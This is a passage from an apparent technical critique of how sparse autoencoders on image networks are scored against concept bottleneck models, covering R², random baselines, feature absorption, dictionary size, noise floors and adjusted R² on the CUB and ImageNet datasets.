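For the whole dataset this is Z = CM with M = 11ᵀ + εI, where 11ᵀ is an m × m matrix of ones, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number.

The latents are nearly identical, but M is invertible, so the mixing loses no information. Adding up all the latents gives m + ε times the number of concepts present in the image. Dividing by m + ε gives that number, N, and then

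cⱼ = (zⱼ − N) / ε

With four concepts and ε = 0.1, an image that contains only the first and third has latents 2.1, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.0. They add up to 8.2, and dividing by 4.1 gives 2, the number of concepts present. The first concept's activation is then (2.1 − 2)/0.1 = 1, and the second's is (2.0 − 2)/0.1 = 0. Every step is linear, so least squares can reproduce the calculation and R² is exactly 1.

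Single latents do much worse. If v is the variance of each concept, latent j has a covariance of (1 + ε)v with its own concept and v with every other concept. Its own variance is ((1 + ε)² + m − 1)v. Its highest correlation with any concept is therefore

(1 + ε) / √((1 + ε)² + m − 1)

which shrinks towards 0 as m grows. With ε = 0.1:

| Concepts (m) | Correlation with own concept | Correlation with any other concept | R² from own latent alone | R² from all latents |
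|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1 |

With 100 concepts, the images that activate a latent most strongly are those with the most concepts of any kind, so nobody could guess from them which concept the latent was supposed to stand for.

A trained SAE is unlikely to produce this code because it is not sparse. With four concepts, every latent is active on 15 out of 16 images. The recovery is also fragile because it relies on differences of 0.1 between latents. In the four-concept case, independent noise of about 5% of each latent's standard deviation would lower R² from 1 to about 0.62. The proposition therefore shows that R² can be perfect even when no single latent correlates strongly with a concept, but it does not show how much the two measures differ in practice.

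The same argument works for any new code z′ = Bz, where B is an invertible matrix. A prediction u + β · z from the old code equals u + β′ · z′ from the new one if β′ = (B⁻¹)ᵀβ. The two codes therefore allow the same predictions, and unpenalized least squares fits equally well with either. The 45-degree rotation in the earlier example is a special case.

A penalty on the coefficients removes this invariance, because β′ can be much larger than β. In the four-concept example, a regression on unmixed latents needs a coefficient of 1 for the matching latent and 0 for the others. After mixing, it needs about 7.6 for one latent and −2.4 for each of the other three.

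### How trained SAEs spread a concept over latents

Training for sparsity discourages codes in which nearly every latent is always active, but a concept can still be divided among several latents. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) documents two ways this happens in SAEs trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B. It studies the first letter of a token, a concept with an unambiguous right answer.

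In feature splitting, a concept that has one latent in a small SAE is split among two or more narrower latents in a larger one. One SAE with about 16,000 latents had one latent for tokens starting with "l" and another for tokens starting with "L". Chanin and colleagues detect such cases by training a classifier on the best latent, adding the next best, and checking for a jump in F1, which combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) and recall (the share of true cases found). In clear cases of splitting, F1 rose by 0.05 to 0.1.

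Splitting a concept across several latents does not lower R², because the regression can add them up. If a concept applies to 10% of inputs and splits evenly into two on/off latents, each has a correlation of about 0.69 with the concept. If it splits into ten, each has a correlation of about 0.30. R² is 1 in both cases. Chanin and colleagues don't consider this kind of splitting much of a problem for interpretability, because a person can still identify both halves.

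Absorption is harder to spot. The token "short" starts with S, so a natural code for it would activate two latents, one for the word and one for the letter. But an SAE can add the "starts with S" direction to the direction of the "short" latent and leave the letter latent off for this word. This makes the code sparser without making the reconstruction worse.

Chanin and colleagues found an example of this in an SAE on layer 3. Latent 6510 seemed to be a decent detector of tokens starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it didn't respond to "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, did. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with that of a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of latent 6510's similarity. But its activation on "short" was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount of the letter direction. Setting latent 1085 to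 zero damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other latent did. When they removed the letter direction from latent 1085 before setting it to zero, the effect was no longer significant.

They also produced absorption in a toy model with four known features. Feature 0 was present in 25% of inputs, and feature 1 in 5%, always together with feature 0. The SAE learned a latent for feature 0 that switched off whenever feature 1 was present, and a latent for feature 1 whose direction was the sum of both features' directions. If each latent is either on or off, the first one alone has an R² of 0.75 for feature 0. A regression that uses both has an R² of 1, because it adds the second latent to the first. A researcher who saw only the R² of 1 could not tell that the first latent misses feature 0 whenever feature 1 is present.

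Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the general latent does not activate at all and a single other latent activates in its place. Karvonen and colleagues later added ways to detect partial absorption and absorption shared among several latents.

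These results are for language models, but the bird data has the kind of hierarchy that causes absorption, because labels are set per species and so belonging to a species implies all of its attributes. If an SAE had one latent for each of the 200 species and none for any attribute, each attribute label would be the sum of the latents for the species that have it, and a regression would predict all 168 labels with an R² of 1. Yet for an attribute shared by 40 equally common species, any one of those latents would have a correlation of only about 0.14 with the label. Real concept activations vary between photographs of the same species, so the R² on them would be lower. Still, given the evidence that bird CBMs respond to cues for species, latents for species or groups of similar species may explain much of the high R² on CUB.

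*AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses another measure of how concepts are spread across latents, the Mutual Information Gap, which compares how informative the best and second-best latents are about a concept. The paper tested GPT-2 with questions about six kinds of biographical fact, such as a person's birth city or university. In a standard SAE, the gap was 0.000 for all six, so the top two latents for each were about equally informative. *AlignSAE* instead reserves a latent for each concept and trains it with labels, which means it no longer finds concepts without supervision.

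### The companion measures

Rocchi and colleagues pair R² with measures that look at directions, at individual latents and at individual images.

Coverage tests the containment hypothesis using only the directions. For each CBM direction, a solver approximates it with a combination of SAE directions with non-negative weights, under a penalty that favours using few of them. Coverage is the total squared length of these combinations divided by the total squared length of the CBM directions. It is near 1 when the SAE's cone contains most of the content of the CBM directions. Unlike the regression behind R², coverage doesn't allow subtraction, so a concept that exists only as a difference between latents would not count as contained.

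Like R², though, coverage does not show whether a combination of SAE directions matches a concept. For example, two SAE directions at 60 degrees on either side of a concept direction add up to it exactly, but each has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with it. Coverage can also be higher for a random SAE than for a trained one.

Geometric alignment compares individual directions. It finds the highest absolute correlation between each SAE latent's direction and any CBM direction, then averages these correlations over all latents. Activation alignment does the same with the values of latents and concepts across the dataset. Rocchi and colleagues often report the mean of the two scores.

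Both averages are taken over the SAE's latents rather than the CBM's concepts, so every latent unrelated to any listed concept lowers them. Suppose 168 of 4,096 latents match the bird concepts perfectly, and each of the other 3,928 has a highest correlation of 0.05. Activation alignment would be about 0.09. It would also be about 0.09 if every latent's highest correlation were 0.09 and no concept had a good match. Rocchi and colleagues acknowledge this effect in their Proposition 4, where an SAE has perfect coverage but low average alignment because many of its latents encode other things. Taking the best latent for each concept and averaging over concepts would avoid this.

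They also use a softer version that averages each latent's correlations with its 20 closest concepts. This is meant to allow for latents that mix several concepts, but a latent that tracks one concept perfectly and is uncorrelated with the other 19 scores only 1/20, or 0.05.

Top-k F1 compares the two models image by image. It first labels each latent with the concept that has the highest absolute correlation with it across the dataset. It then compares the labels of the 20 most active latents in each image with the 20 most active concepts. This is closer to how a person would use an SAE, by reading off the active latents and naming them. But the labels ignore the sign of the correlation, so a latent that is active mainly when a concept is absent can count as evidence for that concept.

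### Six SAE designs on bird photographs

Which SAE design is best depends on the measure. Rocchi and colleagues compared six designs on CUB. Four were TopK, the older type with a size penalty (here called vanilla), BatchTopK, which sets the limit for a whole batch of images, and Jump, which gives each latent a learned threshold. The other two were matching pursuit, which selects latents one at a time to explain what the earlier ones left over, and archetypal SAEs, which restrict the directions to weighted averages of real activations.

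With a vision transformer (ViT) as the image network, the averages over three seeds were:

| SAE design | R² | Top-k F1 | Coverage | Mean alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 0.899 | 0.102 | 0.576 | 0.132 |
| Jump | 0.897 | 0.099 | 0.577 | 0.130 |
| Archetypal | 0.837 | 0.130 | 0.274 | 0.102 |
| BatchTopK | 0.833 | 0.127 | 0.279 | 0.096 |
| TopK | 0.798 | 0.129 | 0.191 | 0.090 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.774 | 0.133 | 0.595 | 0.071 |

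Matching pursuit has the lowest R² and the highest F1, and the two designs with the highest R² have the lowest F1. Matching pursuit's F1 is only about one standard deviation across seeds above that of the archetypal and TopK designs, but its lead over the vanilla SAE is much larger than the variation between seeds. On this network, a researcher who chose a design by R² would therefore reject matching pursuit, even though it does best on individual images.

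The pattern is less consistent on the other networks. With DINOv2, matching pursuit again has the lowest R² (0.832) and the vanilla SAE the highest (0.943), but the archetypal design has the highest F1 (0.125). With ResNet-50, matching pursuit has both the lowest R² (0.686) and the lowest F1 (0.054). The other five have an R² between 0.955 and 0.978, and among them the archetypal design has the lowest R² and the highest F1. These figures come from a later revision of the paper, and the R² values vary far more than the 0.967 to 0.974 quoted earlier for the same task.

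Differences in sparsity may explain some of this, because Rocchi and colleagues matched the designs' sparsity only where feasible. In the experiment mentioned earlier, denser TopK codes on the ViT had higher R², but F1 fell from 0.127 with about 0.1% of latents active to 0.078 with about 5%. In their table, F1 on CUB falls with denser codes for all three networks, although they write that it improves.

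The F1 scores are also very low. The best score for any design and network on CUB is 0.133, and choosing 20 of the 168 concepts at random for each image would give about 0.12. This baseline is rough, since several latents can share a label, which would lower it, and guessing common concepts would raise it. TopK codes on the ViT also have only about 8 active latents per image. If F1 counts only active latents, they can match at most 8 of the 20 concepts, and F1 can't exceed 0.57. Even so, the scores give little reason to think that individual active latents match the concepts in a photograph, although the same SAEs have R² scores of 0.77 to 0.90 on the ViT.

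### The parallel in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they compare image networks with brains or with each other. A common method, linear predictivity, fits a regression from one system's responses to the other's and treats a good fit as a sign of similarity.

Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, tested how well this method distinguishes networks. They computed the similarity of every pair among 35 vision models from six families, such as supervised convolutional networks and self-supervised transformers. They reasoned that a good measure should give higher similarities within a family than between families. They quantified this with d′, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread.

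| Measure | What it allows | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear predictivity | Any linear map | 2.02 |
| Procrustes | Rotations and reflections | 3.03 |
| Soft matching | Pairing individual units | 3.59 |
| Representational similarity analysis | No fitting, compares the distances between images | 3.95 |

Soft matching, unlike R², is sensitive to individual units, and it separated the families much better than regression did. But sensitivity to units can't be the whole explanation, because representational similarity analysis separated the families best, and rotating the activations doesn't change its results. Among the three methods that fit a map, those with more flexible maps separated the families less well.

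*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compared the same two approaches on brain scans of people viewing natural scenes. Networks trained to categorize objects had seemed to model three different visual pathways well, which is suspicious if the pathways do different jobs. Soft matching revealed significant differences between models. In *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function with Generative Modeling*, a study of neurons that respond to motion, Vafaii (2023) likewise argues that alignment with the brain takes more than good regression performance.

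A good fit also doesn't show that two networks compute the same function. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) studied deep linear networks, which can be analysed exactly. In these networks, a change in one layer can cancel a change in the next, so the internal representation can change while the function stays the same. In simulations, how well one network's representation linearly predicted another's depended mostly on the type of solution each had reached, and much less on whether they computed the same function.

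Weak separation between families may reflect something the networks share rather than a fault in the regression. Wu and colleagues point out that they assumed families should differ, and that different kinds of network may converge on similar representations. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) also found that measures of linearly accessible information separated families poorly, and suggests that this information may be more consistent across families than the geometry is.

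### The case for R²

The same defence applies to SAEs. Knowing whether a linear map can recover a concept from the code is useful, even if the map needs many latents. Someone who wants to monitor a concept can use the fitted combination and doesn't need a dedicated latent. A one-to-one match may also be the wrong requirement, since human concepts have the level of detail that people found convenient. Chanin and colleagues give the example of the letter L, for which one latent or separate uppercase and lowercase latents may be more useful, depending on the purpose.

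But the raw activation offers the same thing without an SAE. The case for an SAE is that its individual latents are easier to interpret, and some evidence supports this. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measured how distinctly single units respond to different concepts, using two language models and five datasets. SAE latents separated the concepts better than the models' own neurons did. R² on raw scores cannot show this improvement, because the raw-activation baseline already has an R² of 1.

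Rocchi and colleagues do not overstate what R² shows. They say that a high value means the information in the concept activations can be linearly decoded from the SAE activations, that the prediction may combine many latents, and that none of their measures should be relied on alone. When they describe the high scores of the six designs as "substantial predictive alignment", they mean that the SAE activations predict the concepts well, not that single features match them.

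They also have some evidence that concepts are more concentrated than the worst case allows. In an experiment with photographs of huskies and wolves, they compared selected concepts with every direction in an SAE's dictionary. Each concept was strongly similar to only a few directions and weakly related to most. The comparison used directions rather than activations, so it doesn't establish how many latents the regression depends on. Refitting the regression with only the closest latents for each concept would show how much of the R² those latents account for.

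## Controls: random autoencoders, random concepts and different concept models

An R² of 0.957 is hard to interpret without knowing the R² of an SAE that has learned nothing. Rocchi and colleagues measured this with an untrained TopK SAE, which has the same architecture as the trained one but keeps its random initial weights. They also tried an untrained CBM and CBMs trained in different ways.

### An untrained SAE

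The R² values below are means over three seeds:

| Dataset | Image network | Trained SAE | Untrained SAE | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | ResNet-50 | 0.957 | 0.850 | 0.11 |
| CUB | ViT | 0.807 | 0.707 | 0.10 |
| CUB | DINOv2 | 0.860 | 0.771 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.709 | 0.318 | 0.39 |
| ImageNet | ViT | 0.763 | 0.204 | 0.56 |
| ImageNet | DINOv2 | 0.767 | 0.267 | 0.50 |

The absolute scores are a poor guide to whether an SAE has learned anything. The untrained SAE for ResNet-50 has a higher R² on the bird photographs than the trained SAE for the ViT, and higher than any trained SAE has on ImageNet. It also scores higher than the trained matching pursuit SAE for the same network and photographs, which has an R² of 0.686.

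The gap between trained and untrained autoencoders is more informative. Training raised R² in all six cases, by several times the standard deviation across seeds. The effect was far larger on ImageNet, even though the trained scores were lower there. With the ViT, training reduced the unexplained share of the variance from 80% to 24% on ImageNet, but only from 29% to 19% on CUB.

These baselines apply only to TopK. An untrained vanilla SAE would have about half its latents active on every image, because a random weighted sum is as likely to be positive as negative. Its code would be much denser than an untrained TopK code and would probably predict the concepts better, so a fair test of the six designs would need an untrained version of each.

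### Why random codes predict so well

For ResNet-50, the untrained encoder computes 4,096 random weighted sums of the activation's 2,048 entries. Keeping them all would lose no information, because 2,048 of these sums are enough to solve for the activation. TopK keeps only about 20, but the activation determines which ones. Two images with similar activations will mostly have the same active latents, so the code still records roughly where each activation lies. The regression can then base its predictions on the typical concept activation among images that share an active latent.

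In the extreme case where every photograph of a species had the same activation, the random encoder would produce only 200 different codes, one per species. With 4,096 latents, those codes would almost certainly be linearly independent, so a linear map could match any 200 target values exactly. Every concept would have an R² of 1, even though the SAE had learned nothing. Real photographs of a species differ, but a network trained to classify species tends to give them similar activations.

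ImageNet concepts are harder to predict from a random code because the dataset has 1,000 classes, more varied photographs and many rare concepts. It also has more images per latent, so the regression can't fit chance patterns as easily. This chance fitting (the noise floor) probably accounts for part of the high scores of random codes on CUB.

R² always ranks the trained SAE above the untrained one, but some of the companion measures do not. On CUB with ResNet-50, coverage is 0.65 for the untrained SAE and 0.25 for the trained one. Rocchi and colleagues attribute this to the wider spread of random directions. J. G. Wendel's 1962 theorem implies that 2d random directions in d dimensions, the number given by an expansion factor of 2, have a 50% chance of forming a cone that fills the whole space. Such a cone contains every direction, whether or not it corresponds to a concept.

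Mean alignment doesn't always distinguish the two SAEs either. On CUB with the ViT, it is 0.0922 for the trained SAE and 0.0919 for the untrained one, a difference well within the variation between seeds.

### An untrained concept model

For ResNet-50 on CUB, Rocchi and colleagues also kept the trained SAE and replaced the CBM with a randomly initialized one that had the same number of concepts:

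| SAE | CBM | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | 0.957 |
| Untrained | Trained | 0.850 |
| Trained | Untrained | 0.707 |

Replacing the concepts lowered R² more than replacing the SAE did. The value for the untrained CBM has no reported standard deviation, but the drop of 0.25 is large compared with the variation between seeds elsewhere. Rocchi and colleagues conclude that the measures depend on the human-labelled concepts the CBM has learned.

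This result can also be read as a limit on how well the SAE reconstructs activations. An untrained CBM scores each image along random directions, and its small initial weights probably keep the scores near the middle of the sigmoid, where it is almost linear. By the earlier bound, the average R² over many random directions is at least about as high as the reconstruction R². A score of 0.707 therefore suggests that the SAE reconstructs at most about 71% of the activation's variance.

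Trained concept directions probably score higher because they carry more of the variance than random directions do, and SAEs tend to reconstruct high-variance directions better. But the same could be true of any concepts that help separate species, including ones that mean nothing to people. The untrained CBM lacks both human concepts and training, so comparing it with the trained one can't show which of the two matters.

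### Concept models trained in other ways

Koh and colleagues described three ways to train a CBM. Joint training fits the concept scores and the species classifier together. Sequential training fits the concept scores, freezes them, then fits the classifier to them. Independent training fits the two parts separately. Rocchi and colleagues used joint training for their main results and compared all three on CUB with ResNet-50. For the TopK SAE, R² was 0.944 with joint training, 0.903 with sequential and 0.902 with independent.

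The sequential and independent scores should be nearly equal, because both models learn their concept scores only from the concept labels and the regression never uses the species classifier. The comparison therefore has two kinds of reference rather than three.

Joint training gave a higher R² than independent training for all six SAE designs, by about 0.04 for five of them and 0.14 for matching pursuit. The order of the designs barely changed, which gives some support to Rocchi and colleagues' claim that the choice of CBM does not affect which SAE looks best. But even an increase of 0.04 is more than a third of the gap between a trained and an untrained SAE on this task, so R² values from studies with different CBMs are not directly comparable.

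A likely reason for the increase is that joint training also adjusts concept scores to help identify the species. Suppose two species both have the label "black wings". Sequential training pushes the score towards 1 for both. Joint training does this too, but scoring one species 0.95 and the other 0.80 can reduce its classification loss, because the classifier can use the difference to tell them apart. Differences between species are prominent in the activations of a network trained to identify them, so an SAE is likely to preserve those differences. Joint training may also move the scores closer to 0 or 1, or further away, which would change R² for reasons unrelated to species.

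Rocchi and colleagues warn that joint training can make concepts less faithful to their human meaning, whereas sequential training keeps them closer to the annotations. If so, R² was highest for the reference that was probably the least faithful. An SAE's score can rise because the concepts have become easier to predict, even if they now describe what a person sees less accurately.

### Leakage and class-level labels

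Leakage occurs when a concept score carries information about the class beyond the concept it is named for. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) found that natural remedies did not fully remove it. In the work of Saralajew and colleagues, the wing scores peaked on the bird's head, which suggests that CUB models use similar shortcuts. Leakage probably raises R², because it adds class information to the target that the SAE code is likely to contain too.

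The labels would cause a similar problem even without leakage. For both ImageNet and CUB, Rocchi and colleagues set the labels by majority vote within each class, so all images in a class have the same labels. Any code that linearly separates the classes, like the earlier example with one latent per species, can therefore predict these labels perfectly, even if it contains no information about wings or beaks.

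Real concept activations vary within a class, but this variation may be a small part of the total. Suppose 40 of 200 equally common species have an attribute. The CBM's score for it averages 0.90 for those species and 0.05 for the others, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each species. The variance between species is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.85², or about 0.116, and the variance within species is 0.01. Predicting each photograph's score from its species average alone would give an R² of about 0.92. A researcher could compute this class-average baseline for each concept without an SAE.

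The same concern applies to the wide gaps on ImageNet. They are good evidence that training made the codes more useful for predicting the concept activations, but the trained codes may just be much better at separating the 1,000 classes. That would produce a wide gap even if the codes captured little about the individual concepts.

### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) addresses a similar problem with probes trained on language models. It proposes a control task that gives each distinct word the same random tag wherever it occurs. A probe can learn these tags only by memorizing each word's tag. The paper defines selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

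This changed the interpretation of some of their results. Probes on the first layer of the language model ELMo identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on the second layer, but the second-layer probes were much more selective.

The idea applies well to the bird data, where a concept label depends only on the species, just as a random tag depends only on the word. A researcher could shuffle the attribute lists among the species, so that crows might get the attributes of wrens, then train a new CBM and repeat the regression. Each attribute would be as common as before, and the same attributes would still occur together, but they would no longer describe the birds.

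If R² stayed close to 0.957, the original score would mostly reflect how well the code separates species. A large drop would suggest that the code, the CBM or both depend on real visual similarities between birds with the same attributes. To find out which, the researcher would also need to check how well the new CBM had learned the shuffled labels. This control differs from the untrained CBM because the model is still trained, and only the meaning of the labels is removed.

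### Random baselines in other SAE research

Other studies have randomized different parts of the pipeline to test different things. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs in the usual way, but on language models with random weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*). Using Pythia models of many sizes, they found that in many settings these SAEs had similar reconstruction and automated interpretability scores to SAEs trained on the real models. They recommend running randomized baselines routinely and call for measures of how abstract a feature is.

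Rocchi and colleagues cite this work as a reason for testing an untrained SAE, but their control differs because both of their SAEs encode a trained network. To copy Heap and colleagues' design, a researcher would train an SAE on an untrained ResNet-50 and use the SAE's codes to predict the original CBM's concept activations. A high R² would mean that much of the information was available before the image network was trained.

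*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* took a third approach, training SAEs on language models while keeping one component random. In the baseline closest to an untrained SAE, the encoder's directions stay at their random initial values, and training adjusts only the decoder and the thresholds at which latents become active. This is a demanding comparison for the regression test, which uses the codes but not the decoder.

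When a classifier could use only the best latent for each concept, the random encoder with 225 active latents reached an accuracy of 0.65, compared with 0.70 for the fully trained SAE and 0.50 for chance. The proposed explanation is that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by luck. In another comparison, the two differed more clearly in reconstruction, with the random encoder explaining 60% of the variance and the fully trained SAE explaining 85%.

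The baseline that came closest to full training on most measures was only partly random, because its decoder directions could move as long as their cosine similarity with their starting values stayed at or above 0.8. It explained 79% of the variance, and its average interpretability score in a separate comparison was 0.88, against 0.90 for full training. But this constraint leaves a lot of room for learning. A direction can turn by about 37 degrees, so a latent that starts at right angles to a feature can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it.

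When the directions were completely fixed, the explained variance fell to 58%, and scores on a test of editing facts in the model fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. Full training therefore improves some results. *Sanity Checks* presents the findings as a criticism of current evaluation methods rather than of SAEs, and suggests that a design that clearly beat the baselines would offer stronger evidence of real feature learning.

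In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested which measures could distinguish trained SAEs for image models from an untrained TopK SAE and from random activations. They used human labels as the target instead of a CBM's scores, on CUB and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The untrained SAE scored higher than the trained ones on a measure of how well the code preserves which images are close together. This fits the explanation that random codes predict well because random projections largely preserve closeness. Another measure, based on whether the images that activate a latent resemble one another, hardly changed.

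The paper's own matching score did separate trained from untrained SAEs. It treats each latent as on or off, selects up to three latents per concept, and counts the concept as present if any of them is on. A second version, closer to linear regression, uses the latents' actual values with non-negative weights. This version clearly favoured trained SAEs on COCO, but on CUB their advantage was close to zero, and the untrained SAE did better when the score could use only one latent per concept. Together with the narrow R² gaps on CUB, this suggests that the bird data is a weak test of whether an SAE has learned anything, at least for methods based on linear fits.

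To avoid the problem of class-level labels, Klotz and colleagues also used an image generator to change one attribute of a photographed bird, for example from a solid to a spotted breast, while keeping its identity, pose and background. They then checked whether the latents matched to that attribute switched on or off as expected. A latent that only identifies the species should not respond to such a change. The untrained SAE and the random activations scored close to zero on this test.

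Klotz and colleagues subtract the untrained SAE's matching score before comparing dictionaries. They calculate a separate baseline for each dictionary size because the untrained SAE's score rises steadily with the number of latents. Subtracting the untrained SAE's R² in the same way would reduce R² from 0.957 to 0.11 for ResNet-50 on CUB and from 0.763 to 0.56 for the ViT on ImageNet, reversing their order.

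## How dictionary size changes R²

R² also needs a correction for dictionary size, because adding latents raises it even when they carry no information about the concepts. This matters most for the bird photographs, where the larger dictionaries probably have more latents than there were images in the regression.

### The expansion experiment

Rocchi and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with one, two, four and eight times as many latents as the activation has entries. For ResNet-50 that means 2,048 to 16,384 latents. The activations of the ViT and DINOv2 have only 768 entries, so their dictionaries run from 768 to 6,144. The R² values are means over three seeds:

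| Dataset | Image network | ×1 | ×2 | ×4 | ×8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | ResNet-50 | 0.879 | 0.952 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CUB | ViT | 0.731 | 0.808 | 0.875 | 0.977 |
| CUB | DINOv2 | 0.794 | 0.859 | 0.926 | 1.000 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.655 | 0.711 | 0.779 | 0.844 |
| ImageNet | ViT | 0.672 | 0.763 | 0.797 | 0.834 |
| ImageNet | DINOv2 | 0.694 | 0.767 | 0.803 | 0.841 |

As the dictionary grows, R² rises at every step until it reaches 1, while activation alignment falls in all six rows. On ImageNet, alignment drops from 0.207 to 0.117 for ResNet-50 and from 0.459 to 0.239 for the ViT.

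Rocchi and colleagues attribute the rise in R² to capacity. A larger dictionary can hold more distinct directions, so it captures more of the concept space but also spreads that content over more latents. They see a "sweet spot" at about ×2, after which returns diminish and coverage levels off.

The paper's own figures only partly support this. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the three doublings add 0.057, 0.068 and 0.065 to R², so there is no slowdown after ×2. With the ViT, the gain drops from 0.091 for the first doubling to 0.034 and 0.037 for the next two, but R² is still rising at ×8. DINOv2 behaves similarly. Coverage rises mostly after ×2, going from 0.17 at ×2 to 0.94 at ×8 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and from 0.01 to 0.76 for the ViT.

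Top-k F1 is a better reason to choose ×2, since it peaks there for the ViT on both datasets and for DINOv2 on ImageNet. But it peaks at ×1 for DINOv2 and ResNet-50 on CUB, and it hardly changes for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The paper's main text describes F1 as declining with dictionary size, while its appendix describes it as improving. Choosing ×2 is therefore a judgment about how to weigh the measures against each other, since choosing by R² alone would always lead to the largest dictionary.

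The fall in activation alignment is also hard to interpret because the measure averages over latents. In the earlier example with 168 perfect matches, alignment would fall from 0.13 with 2,048 latents to 0.06 with 16,384, even though no concept loses its match.

Dictionary size also complicates comparisons between networks. At ×2 on the bird photographs, ResNet-50 has the highest R² of the three, but its dictionary has 4,096 latents and the others have 1,536. With 2,048 latents, ResNet-50 has an R² of 0.879, while DINOv2 has 0.859 with 1,536 latents and 0.926 with 3,072. At equal dictionary sizes, ResNet-50 would probably not have a higher R² than DINOv2.

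### The noise floor

Least squares can use any latent to reduce its errors, including one that has nothing to do with the concept. If p latents carry no information about a concept, and the regression has an intercept and n images to fit, the expected in-sample R² is

p / (n − 1)

This noise floor is a standard statistical result, not a finding of Rocchi and colleagues. The n concept activations form a vector with n entries. Subtracting their mean makes the entries sum to zero, so the vector can vary in only n − 1 independent directions. The p latents, treated the same way, span p of those directions, and R² is the share of the concept vector's squared length that lies in their span. If the concept vector is unrelated to the latents, it is no more likely to lie along their directions than along any others, so on average p/(n − 1) of its squared length falls in their span.

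The four-image example from earlier gives the same answer by counting. The latent was 2 on two of the images and 0 on the other two. If someone shuffles the concept activations among the images, only the way they split into two pairs affects R², and there are three possible splits:

| Split of the concept activations | R² |
|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 and 0.3, 0.7 and 0.1 | 0.1 |
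| 0.9 and 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3 | 0 |

The splits are equally likely, and their mean R² is 1/3, or p/(n − 1) for p = 1 latent and n = 4 images. A second unrelated latent would raise the mean to 2/3, and a third would allow an exact fit.

Sparsity does not lower the floor. A latent active on five photographs out of thousands raises the floor as much as one active on half of them, provided the other latents cannot already reproduce its values. Pooling across concepts does not change the floor either, because it is the same for every concept, whatever the concept's variance.

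CUB is a small dataset, so the floor, meaning the R² expected by chance, is high. If the regression were fit on the 5,994 photographs in CUB's standard training split, the floor would be 0.34 with 2,048 latents, 0.68 with 4,096, and 1 with 5,993.

Chance fitting also adds to the variance that the latents really explain. In the earlier case, the species alone accounts for 92% of the variance in a concept's activations, and telling 200 species apart takes 199 of the 5,993 directions. If a code has 4,096 latents that together identify the species and are otherwise unrelated to the concept, the other 3,897 directions fit about two thirds of the remaining 8% by chance, and R² comes out at about 0.97. This is higher than the 0.952 of the trained SAE of that size, even though such a code would contain nothing about wings or beaks beyond what the species implies.

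### Exact fits on the bird photographs

Once the latents span all n − 1 directions, the regression reproduces every concept activation exactly, as it would any other list of n numbers, such as the times of day when the photos were taken. An R² of 1 at that point reflects the number of latents and is not evidence about the concepts.

This very likely explains the R² of 1.0000 for ResNet-50 with 8,192 latents, which earlier suggested an in-sample fit. On CUB, the mean R² is also 1.0000 for ResNet-50 with 16,384 latents and for DINOv2 with 6,144. All three dictionaries have more latents than there are photographs in either half of the CUB split. No dictionary with 4,096 or fewer latents reaches 1. If the regression had used all 11,788 photographs, 6,144 or 8,192 latents would almost certainly not have been enough for an exact fit.

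That the regression was fit and scored on the same half of the split is still an inference, but it correctly predicts where R² reaches 1 in all cases except one. The exception is the ViT, which also has 6,144 latents at ×8 but has an R² of 0.977.

Inactive latents could explain the exception. A latent that is zero on every photograph adds no direction, so only latents that are active somewhere and independent of one another count. If chance fitting accounts for the whole gap between 0.977 and a true value of about 0.74 (the adjusted figure below), the ViT's latents span roughly 5,500 directions, and about one latent in ten is inactive or redundant. DINOv2 needs at least 5,993 independent latents out of 6,144 to fit the training half exactly, or 5,793 to fit the test half, so almost all of its latents must be active and independent.

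### Adjusted R²

Statisticians have a standard correction for chance fitting, the adjusted R²:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1) / (n − p − 1)

Fitting p latents shrinks the unexplained variance by a factor of about (n − p − 1)/(n − 1), even if they are useless, and the formula undoes the shrinkage. For ResNet-50 at ×2, the unexplained share is 0.048 and the factor is 1,897/5,993, or about 0.32. Dividing gives 0.15, so the adjusted R² is 0.85. The same arithmetic for every CUB dictionary with fewer latents than photographs, taking n as 5,994, gives:

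| Image network | Latents | Noise floor | R² | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 0.34 | 0.879 | 0.82 |
| ResNet-50 | 4,096 | 0.68 | 0.952 | 0.85 |
| ViT | 768 | 0.13 | 0.731 | 0.69 |
| ViT | 1,536 | 0.26 | 0.808 | 0.74 |
| ViT | 3,072 | 0.51 | 0.875 | 0.74 |
| DINOv2 | 768 | 0.13 | 0.794 | 0.76 |
| DINOv2 | 1,536 | 0.26 | 0.859 | 0.81 |
| DINOv2 | 3,072 | 0.51 | 0.926 | 0.85 |

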